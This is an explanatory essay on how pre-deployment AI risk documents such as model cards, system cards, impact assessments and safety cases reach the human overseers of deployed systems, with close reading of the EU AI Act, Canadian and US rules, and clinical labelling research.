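# From pre-deployment risk assessment to run-time oversight of AI systems

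## What is written before deployment, and who oversees the system afterwards?

Pre-deployment risk assessment means finding out, before an AI system goes into use, how it could fail and whom it could harm. Run-time oversight means watching the system while people are using it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Different people usually do the two jobs, often in different organisations. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, does most of the testing. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank, supplies most of the people who watch it, called overseers.

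Pre-deployment risk assessment and run-time oversight are connected mostly by risk documents, in which providers and deployers record a system's hazards and limits. Designers remove some of the hazards by changing the system or adding technical safeguards. Overseers deal with the remaining, or residual, risk. If they do not know what that risk is, they have to discover it case by case.

### Four kinds of risk document

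An impact assessment is a structured account, written before a system is used, of whom it could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that had found 38 distinct methods by 2021, with different topics and layouts. Who writes the assessment also varies. Under the EU AI Act, the deployer writes it for certain high-risk uses by public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and insurers. It covers the affected groups, the risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight and the plans for managing risk. Canadian federal departments must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score sets the planned system's impact level. They must also publish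 the result, according to the Government of Canada's online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*.

ISO/IEC's international standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Its headings show roughly what a full assessment covers: intended and unintended uses, data, models, the places and languages of deployment, the people affected, benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse, and measures in response. It also has headings for approval and for later monitoring and review. An assessment's first readers are therefore the managers who approve a system and the specialists who check compliance. Bogucka and colleagues designed their own template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and the people who evaluated it expected to use it before deployment, as a guide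 during design and for compliance.

A model card is a short standard document in which the developer states a model's intended use, test performance and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because people kept discovering biases in models only after release, often because the biases had affected them. For instance, commercial face recognition failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT. The proposed card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Under intended use, the developer also lists out-of-scope uses, in the style of warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens"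 (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The quantitative section matters most for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to break results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age together with skin type, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. An overseer can use this breakdown to decide which cases to check more closely. The paper lists seven kinds of reader, including model developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, but not staff who check outputs day to day. The closest are practitioners who want to track a model's performance over time.

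A system card covers more than a model card, because a model is only one component of a product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product. It lists four kinds of content for a system card: an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, evaluation results, and limitations and known biases. It calls the last of these perhaps the most actionable, since an organisation adopting the system can use a known weakness to decide where a person must check an output before anyone acts on it. The card can then directly inform oversight, provided that someone in the organisation uses it this way.

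Practice varies a great deal. Meta has published 22 cards for general users on systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyber capabilities, agentic safety and alignment. Anthropic publishes such a card with every release and separately issues risk reports that cover all its models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) also offers condensed versions of its cards. Some findings in the full card bear on how a person should supervise the model. For example, testers in the biology evaluations reported that the model offered optimistic plans and revised them readily when challenged, so users who knew how to challenge it caught errors that others carried forward.

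A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition closely follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also quotes. The organisation responsible for the system normally writes the case, and a regulator or senior manager decides whether to accept it. The case has a main claim, for instance that the system is acceptably safe in a particular clinic. Narrower claims support the main claim, and evidence supports the narrower claims. At each step, the author has to explain why the evidence is good enough. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram.

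Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. They stress that a safety case should be kept up to date from the start of development until the system's retirement. Safety engineers call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and one that nobody opens again "shelf-ware". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) likewise treats the case as a shared way of managing safety, of which the document is only one part. Because the argument consists of explicit claims about a particular setting, later events can contradict it, and engineers can attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, to individual claims.

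Feakins and colleagues think that much recent work on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has lost this quality. They say researchers in that field mostly use tests on a finished model to argue that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. The criticism is fair to the emphasis of that work but should not be pushed too far, since they acknowledge that the work includes continuous monitoring after deployment and that the field is young. The emphasis matters for oversight because a team that writes a safety case to settle a release decision has little reason to reopen it once the decision is made.

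### What human oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law requires it. People also use the word "oversight" more broadly, for anything from a stop button to an annual audit. The paper's framework came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025.

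"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train the person who fills it, so casual monitoring by a colleague does not count. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. A person's signature on every output is not enough to show that. The framework has three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system together do better than either could alone.

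Overseers work in a loop. They monitor the system and its outputs, assess the risk of what they find, decide whether to act, intervene if needed, and keep monitoring to see the effect. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist notices that the tool has produced a false result, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and corrects the report. The radiologist is both a user and an overseer, since the framework describes roles and one person can hold several.

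The same loop runs at three layers, over different stretches of time:

- In real-time oversight, a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm, as the radiologist does.
- In systemic oversight, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many cases, such as a slow decline in accuracy, and may retrain the system or change how staff use it.
- In compliance oversight, officers enforce regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might, for example, use patient reports to order a retraining.

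The layers depend on one another. A radiologist can correct one report but cannot retrain the tool, so they must be able to alert someone who can.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to act. The relevant information must be available in time, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. The action itself must be feasible, given the time, effort and cost involved and the harm that a mistaken intervention could do. The seminar's own report, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, has a shorter list of what an overseer needs: access to the relevant knowledge,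 causal power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. Productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly can undermine those intentions, and so defeat oversight even by people who have all the knowledge and power they need.

Oversight is also made harder by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The second error is harder to notice because the overseer sees nothing unusual, and has a reason to look only if they already know what kinds of problems the system misses.

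A risk document could supply such knowledge, and the framework has a place for it. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for planning oversight, in which an organisation describes the AI system, including its "known limitations or failure modes", and the overseers' tasks, authority and decision rules. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps planners think, but the exercise did not measure whether overseers working under such a plan catch more errors.

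### From a written finding to an intervention

A finding made before deployment can protect people through human oversight only if six steps happen in order. The first three get the information to the overseer. In the fourth, the overseer notices and interprets a cue while the system is running, and in the fifth, someone is able to intervene. In the sixth, the people who maintain the document learn what happened.

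1. Someone records the finding. The link breaks if testers never examined the group or condition in question, or if they published only an average that conceals it.
2. Someone passes it on to the people who will oversee the system. The link breaks if the finding stays in the provider's files, or gets as far as the deployer's purchasing or legal department and stops there.
3. The overseer reads it, or learns it in training. Here a break may look like a long technical document that staff have on file and never open, or a briefing that took place before the present overseer was hired.
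4. The overseer recognises it in a live case. An overseer may be able to recite the limitation and still not connect it with the person concerned, because the screen does not show the relevant detail or because automation bias has dulled attention.
5. Someone with authority and time acts on it. The link breaks if the overseer sees the problem but may not override the system, or has a queue that leaves a minute for each case.
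6. Someone feeds the result back into the document. If the overseer quietly fixes the case and nobody logs it, the next overseer starts from the same old text.

A good outcome does not show that the pre-deployment findings reached the overseer, since an experienced overseer may catch an error without knowing about the documented weakness.

In an invented example, a company sells hospitals an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In testing, the alert catches 80 of every 100 sepsis cases overall but only 55 of every 100 among patients on dialysis, and the company puts both figures in the model card. The hospital's digital team turns the second figure into a one-line warning for the kidney ward, and a new night nurse reads it during induction. Some months later, a dialysis patient becomes cold and confused, but the screen shows no alert. The nurse remembers that the alert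 is less reliable for dialysis patients, takes blood cultures under a standing order and calls the doctor. The next morning the nurse logs the missed case, and a safety officer sends it to the company with several others so that the company can revise the card. Any of these steps could have failed. If the company had published only the overall figure, the hospital would have had no dialysis figure to pass on. If the hospital had simply filed the card with the purchase contract, the nurse would never have seen the warning. Even after reading it, the nurse might have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance, which is automation bias. If ward rules had allowed blood cultures only after an alert, the nurse would have had to wait even after recognising the problem. And if nobody had logged the case, the company would have kept publishing the old figure.

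## What does the law require overseers to be told?

In the sepsis example, the nurse knew about dialysis patients because the hospital's digital team chose to write a warning and the ward chose to teach it. The EU AI Act comes close to requiring this hand-over. The provider must tell the deployer about a system's known limits, and the deployer must assign oversight to competent people. But the Act doesn't require the deployer to give those people its own impact assessment, and it rarely specifies in advance a condition under which they must act.

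### Which systems, and from when

The oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

The high-risk duties described below do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for Annex I products. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. A system already on the market by the start date for its category is exempt unless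 its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One related duty already applies, though the Omnibus weakened it. Article 4 concerns the "AI literacy" of staff who operate any AI system, high-risk or not. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that providers and deployers formerly had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could. They must now take measures to support the development of literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

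### One risk, article by article

Suppose a company sells cities a system that screens applications for housing benefit and recommends approval or rejection to a caseworker, who makes the decision. In testing, the system wrongly recommends rejection for 3 of every 100 eligible applicants, but for 14 of every 100 of those whose pay varies from month to month. Because benefits decisions are on the Annex III list and a city is a public body, all the articles below would apply.

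Under Article 9 (risk management), the company must deal with the finding. It must identify and evaluate the risks, remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and control those it cannot eliminate. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Suppose the company retrains the system, reduces the 14 to 9, and judges the rest acceptable as long as a person checks those cases. It records all this in its technical documentation, which under Article 11 is meant for the authorities and the bodies that certify products. Article 11 does not entitle the city to a copy.

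Article 13 requires the company to give the city instructions for use. These must describe the human oversight measures and any known or foreseeable circumstance that may affect accuracy or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must include results for particular groups only "when appropriate". The company would therefore find it hard to leave out variable pay altogether, but it might mention the problem in a sentence and omit the figure of 9 in 100. The instructions must go to the deployer, which is an organisation, so the company complies with this article even if they never leave the city's purchasing department.

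Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", monitor the system, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Here the company could make the screen flag every applicant with variable pay, or it could write in the instructions that caseworkers should recalculate such incomes by hand. Caseworkers would see the written advice only if the city passed it on, whereas they would see the flag regardless.

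The duty in Article 14 has two weaknesses. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much an overseer needs to understand. It also falls on the provider, which does not employ the caseworkers and may never meet them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the city, to use the system according to its instructions and monitor it on that basis. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The natural reading is that this training includes the limits described in the instructions, since nobody can monitor a system on the basis of instructions they have never seen. But the article does not list what the training must contain, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It is unclear whether a city would comply if it had one IT officer monitor the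 system by the instructions and gave the caseworkers half a day of training on AI in general.

Official guidance may settle the point, because the Omnibus requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

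Article 27 requires the city to write its own fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system, taking the company's information into account. This assessment may be more useful to a caseworker than the company's instructions, because the city knows its applicants. It might know, for instance, that a third of them work irregular shifts, so a limitation that was minor in the company's tests would be a daily problem in the benefits office.

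The city must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. Article 27 names no other recipient. The Omnibus made the assessment easier to write, since the city may now refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it, but did not add a recipient. The hospital in the sepsis example might not have to write this assessment, because Article 27 applies to the uses in Annex III and not to AI that is high-risk only as part of a medical device.

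Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the company to collect and review experience from the system's use so that it can correct problems. Some of that experience comes from deployers, who must inform the company "where relevant". The system must also log events automatically, and the city must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. But when a caseworker corrects a wrong rejection, the company may have no usable record of it, because the Act does not expressly require logs to record such corrections and the reasons for them. The original Act planned a binding template for the company's monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

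### Two duties the Act does not contain

None of these provisions requires the city to show its impact assessment to the caseworkers who oversee the system, even though the Act requires deployers to inform many other people. A deployer must tell the authority the results of the assessment. If it is an employer, it must tell workers and their representatives when the workers will be subject to a high-risk system. It must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

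The Omnibus added an explicit duty to disclose weaknesses, but this duty applies between companies. Under the amended Article 25, if a second company turns an existing system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider, the first must inform it of "known limitations and failure modes". The duty does not apply if the first company has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The first company can now be fined for breaching the duty.

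The duty to give overseers the "necessary" training arguably already covers the risks identified in the assessment. If the city's own assessment named variable pay as a risk and its caseworkers had never heard of it, the city would struggle to show that it had trained them adequately. But this duty would mostly help after somebody had been harmed and had complained. It does not explicitly require a city official to send the assessment to the benefits office once it is finished, though national rules could. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that national authorities may go beyond it, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers. On that reading, a member state could require deployers to brief their overseers on the assessment.

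The Act contains nearly as little about triggers, which are observable conditions, fixed in advance, that oblige a named person or mechanism to take a stated action. The closest general rule is in Article 26. If a deployer has reason to consider that a system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights law, it must report immediately. These rules specify the action and the organisation that must take it, but whether there is "reason to consider" a risk is a judgement. The Act does not require the city to decide beforehand that, say, five overturned rejections in a week would be sufficient reason, or to name the person who counts them.

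Article 27 also comes close, since the city must describe what it will do if a risk materialises, but it could meet that requirement with either a real trigger or a sentence about reviewing complaints. Article 9 requires numerical thresholds only for testing, so the Act does not require anyone to keep checking them once the system is running.

Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, is the one clear exception. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule specifies an observable condition and a definite action, and it applies to every match. National or EU law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. However, lawmakers chose this trigger for a whole class of systems, and it does not depend on what anybody found when testing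 a particular one.

### The clause on automation bias

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. The reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history gives little explanation for it.

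The provider's duty is to enable awareness, and a warning in the training material or a reminder on the screen might be enough to meet it. The provider does not have to show that overseers then rely on the system less. The clause places no matching duty on the deployer, who has a general duty to choose and train suitable people.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division does not fit the causes of the bias. Psychologists attribute it partly to the design of the system, which the provider controls, but also to the individual, their motivation and the organisation around them. If the city expects each caseworker to clear 60 applications a day, caseworkers can keep up only by accepting the recommendation. The city can change that target and the software company cannot, but the clause on automation bias does not bind the city. The deployer's duty to give overseers the "necessary support"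 might cover an impossible workload, though the Act does not say so. A design that encourages over-reliance is also not a ground for classifying a system as high-risk.

Compliance is also hard to prove. If a caseworker accepts 97 of 100 recommended rejections, that could be automation bias, or the system could have been right 97 times. To tell which, an inspector needs to know the correct decision in each case, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is difficult or impossible to establish for many oversight decisions. Even a clear mistake does not prove automation bias, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the system. The Act's definition of automation bias adds to the difficulty. It describes the bias only as relying too much on an output, which Laux and Ruschemeier find legally convenient but scientifically simplified. The definition fits a caseworker who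 approves a wrong rejection better than a nurse who misses a patient because no alert appeared.

They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias as a risk in its own right instead of only requiring awareness of it. This would go further, since a provider or deployer would have to reduce the bias. It would also make the problem of proof more pressing, because an authority would need a way to measure whether they had succeeded.

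### How an inspector could test oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. In one, an auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been told about over-reliance and adequately trained on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and resembles existing audits, but an office could pass every check even if nobody there ever catches an error.

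The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. Researchers could also compare different screens, training courses or working conditions. Such an experiment tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and requires specialists in human behaviour, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

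Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and running an experiment only where its result is not clear enough. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether the oversight works, and an experiment would be most useful in those cases. Inspectors could instead choose where to run experiments by risk or at random. For the housing system, they could slip a few wrongly rejected applicants with variable pay into the queue and count how many of these rejections the caseworkers overturn. That would test whether the caseworkers had learned of the documented weakness.

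The paper is a position paper and tests neither method. Its warning about the lack of standards is still hard to dismiss, because without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best available.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up work on those standards so that they would be available by the end of 2026, partly by giving six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published its version of the draft on human oversight in August 2026 as part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN took comments until 7 October, so the text may still change.

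The draft's headings go beyond the wording of the Act to include reaction timeframes, interventions triggered by an alert, limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures, and testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. If the final clauses are as specific as those headings, a provider following the standard would have to consider something much closer to a trigger for intervention. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

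### Canada and the United States

Unlike the EU Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, uses the result of an impact assessment to determine how far people must be involved. The department's score on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire puts the system at one of four levels. At Levels I and II, the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the department must build in defined points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. At Level III, staff must also complete courses on the system. At Level IV, these courses recur, and the department must have a way to verify that staff have taken them.

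This links the assessment to later oversight, but only coarsely, because the level reflects the total score. In a housing system at Level III, a caseworker would make every final decision but might not know about the problem with variable pay. Departments must publish their assessments, so the caseworker could look it up, but the Directive does not require caseworkers to do so. Planned safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15%, which can move a system from Level III to Level II and so remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

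The US Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before using it, monitor it afterwards, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

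The memorandum also requires agencies to train the people who operate high-impact AI well enough to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The agency is usually the deployer, so this duty, unlike the one in the EU's clause on automation bias, falls on the organisation that employs the overseers and sets their workload. As in the EU, though, the agency can keep the training separate from the impact assessment, and the memorandum does not require the trainer to have read the assessment.

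## What do the documents contain, and do front-line staff read them?

A trainer who has read a risk assessment can pass on only what it contains. An overseer may not learn about one of the system's limits because nobody wrote it down clearly, nobody delivered it, or the overseer never read it.

Better testing and plainer writing would help when a document leaves out a limit, and a duty to hand documents over would help when the limit is written down but kept in an office. Neither would do much about a warning that staff can open but don't. A dispute in the United States over model cards in hospital software was largely about which of these problems had occurred. The federal government settled it in October 2026 by abolishing the cards.

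### Limits that are missing or too vague to use

Many developers don't document their models' limitations. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. The count is now old, and it is better evidence of which sections are missing than of how good the completed ones are, since a developer can fill a limitations section with a single sentence saying that the model may be biased.

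*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, who thought that developers underused warnings, gave them too little prominence and worded them too vaguely. A nurse who reads that "performance may vary between patient groups" still does not know which patients to check. A more specific warning, such as that a sepsis model is not meant for patients who have already had one episode of sepsis, would let the nurse quickly identify those patients.

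Documents sometimes omit a weakness because nobody has looked for it. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a well-known case in a letter to the federal government. Hospitals and insurers across the country used an algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care. It used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate their medical need. Black patients have less access to care, so their care tends to cost less even when they are just as ill, and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed. Researchers published this finding in *Science* in 2019, when the tool was already in wide use. A vendor that had never compared patients by race could not have warned hospitals about the gap. But a statement that the tool measured cost would have given hospitals a reason to ask whether cost was the right measure.

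In other cases the vendor could not have written the warning, because the harm comes from what the deployer does with the output. The University of California San Francisco reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments. Staff used it to decide which slots to double-book, and poorer and marginalised patients ended up sharing slots more often than others. A vendor's model card would be unlikely to mention that risk, but the clinic's own impact assessment could have covered it.

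Hospitals do not always do this work. In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into how healthcare providers address racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. Many of the hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and reported that vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer. The inquiry therefore found both kinds of loss. Vendors had not shared some of the information they had, and neither they nor the hospitals had tried to answer other questions.

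### A one-page label for clinicians

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed the "Model Facts" label, the best-known attempt to describe a model's limits to front-line staff. The one-page label is for clinicians who use a model's output in their decisions, and its layout is based on the product information for food, drugs and medical devices.

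The idea came from a planning discussion about a model a team had built to estimate, at admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay. The team had agreed to use it to start conversations about goals of care and palliative care earlier. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The model had performed well on past data, at other hospitals and in live use, so the team had no obvious reason to refuse on grounds of accuracy.

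A model that researchers at Microsoft had described in 2015 made the team hesitate. It rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals had been sending the patients with asthma to intensive care, where they got more treatment. The model had not been trained to decide who needed less treatment, and a hospital that used its scores that way would have taken away the care that had kept the death rate low.

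This kind of misuse happens. Mingels cites INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence for breast cancer patients who have completed curative treatment. In one study, it was used to guide the choice of initial treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

A Model Facts label starts with the model's name, location and version. It then summarises the model, explains how it calculates a score, and reports how well it performed and on whom. After that come two sections that Sendak and colleagues say publications about models rarely discuss, "Uses and directions" and "Warnings". Their worked example is a sepsis model, and the warnings on it are:

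- Use the model only in settings where someone has evaluated it.
- Do not use it after a patient has developed a first episode of sepsis.
- Do not use it in an intensive care unit without further evaluation.
- Do not let it assign treatment automatically.

A doctor can check the first three against the patient and the ward without knowing any statistics, and the fourth is an instruction to whoever sets up the software.

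Sendak and colleagues criticize a figure that developers commonly report instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model will rank a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not. It does not account for how common the condition is, which affects how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose an alert catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have sepsis, it flags 16 of the 20 and 98 others, so about one alert in seven is right. If 200 of the 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two alerts in three are right. The AUC could be the same in both settings, but a nurse should respond to the alert quite differently in each.

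For this reason, a hospital that adopts the model is supposed to write a new label with performance figures for its own patients, keep track of versions, and have a committee approve the label, much as hospital committees oversee medicines. This moves part of the writing from the vendor to the deployer, and a hospital without the staff to test a model locally can't produce a proper label.

Sendak and colleagues wanted their label criticised and revised before anyone adopted it. They noted that researchers had tested comparable "Drug Facts" boxes for medicines in several randomised trials, and that the label still needed rigorous testing. Six years later, Mingels wrote that it had still not been thoroughly tested.

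They also did not settle how to deliver the label, which could go in the patient record, a separate application or an online registry. A text message triggered by a model is a harder case, because the clinician who receives it may not realise that a model was involved. They argue that publishing the label would not be enough, citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed that information is easy to make public but that the people who need it may still be unable to find, understand or judge it.

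### What clinicians ask for

Mingels interviewed 16 likely readers, each of whom looked at three documents describing the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label, and a completed checklist for TRIPOD-AI, a standard for reporting prediction models in journal articles. Participants found strengths in each document but thought none was sufficient alone.

Most clinicians and experts wanted above all to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had included and left out. One clinician, looking at data from a Dutch population, was willing to extrapolate from it but still wanted to see the patients' characteristics. The TRIPOD-AI example came close to providing this information in a passage on "class imbalance", meaning that some categories of patient are much more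 common in the data than others. Clinicians thought the passage very important but found its wording overwhelming. They suggested a table or a graph, or an interactive tool for making the comparison.

Participants also wanted performance figures relevant to clinical decisions and, as Sendak and colleagues had expected, had trouble with the AUC. They preferred to see the essentials first, with optional further detail, in the software they already use.

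"Active warnings" also came up. Even a well-written document helps only if someone opens it. If the software warned clinicians whenever they opened the record of a patient unlike those in the training data, they would not have to remember this limit or look it up.

The study is small, and its participants were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Mingels recruited them through professional contacts and LinkedIn, and stopped at a quota of eight per group rather than waiting until interviews produced no new ideas. All the clinicians worked in academic medical centres or a specialised institute, and all had already come across AI at work. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. The three documents also differed in both content and layout, with bullet points in one, prose in another and a table in a third, so it is hard to know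 whether people were reacting to the content or the layout.

Wanting information is also different from using it. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. A clinician with that much time to study a model card may well ask for more detail, but the same clinician may not open the card at all during a night shift.

### Compulsory model cards in American hospital software

The United States could have measured that gap, because it put model cards into software that nearly every hospital uses. The federal government certifies electronic health record systems, which hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programmes. According to a federal report cited by the California Department of Justice, about three in four office-based doctors and almost all non-federal acute care hospitals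 use certified products.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the certification programme. In January 2024 it published the HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, vendors whose certified software included a tool for predicting, say, sepsis or a patient's return to hospital had to let users see 31 items of information about that tool, called "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal, these cover the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and intended patients, known risks and limits, training data, validation results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

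HTI-1 addressed two of the reasons users may not learn about a product's limits. It required vendors to write down known risks and to include them in the product itself, so that a purchasing department could not withhold them, but it left users to decide whether to read them.

The office reasoned that hospitals with better information would choose and use more accurate tools, and it estimated that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

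On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the model cards became compulsory, the office then called ASTP/ONC set out a plan to abolish them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule known as HTI-5. One reason was that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review whatever they had done under it. The office conceded that it had proposed the cards more than six months before that order existed, but said that many of its assumptions and aims had matched those of the order.

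It also gave four practical reasons:

- Most clinical users lack the time or the technical background to engage with the information while they are caring for patients.
- The expected savings had not appeared, and the office had found no research showing that the cards helped hospitals to evaluate AI or use it well.
- The rule covered vendors of certified software but not the many other companies selling similar AI to hospitals, and the office had no legal power to cover them all.
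- Vendors found the requirements burdensome and said that they held back innovation.

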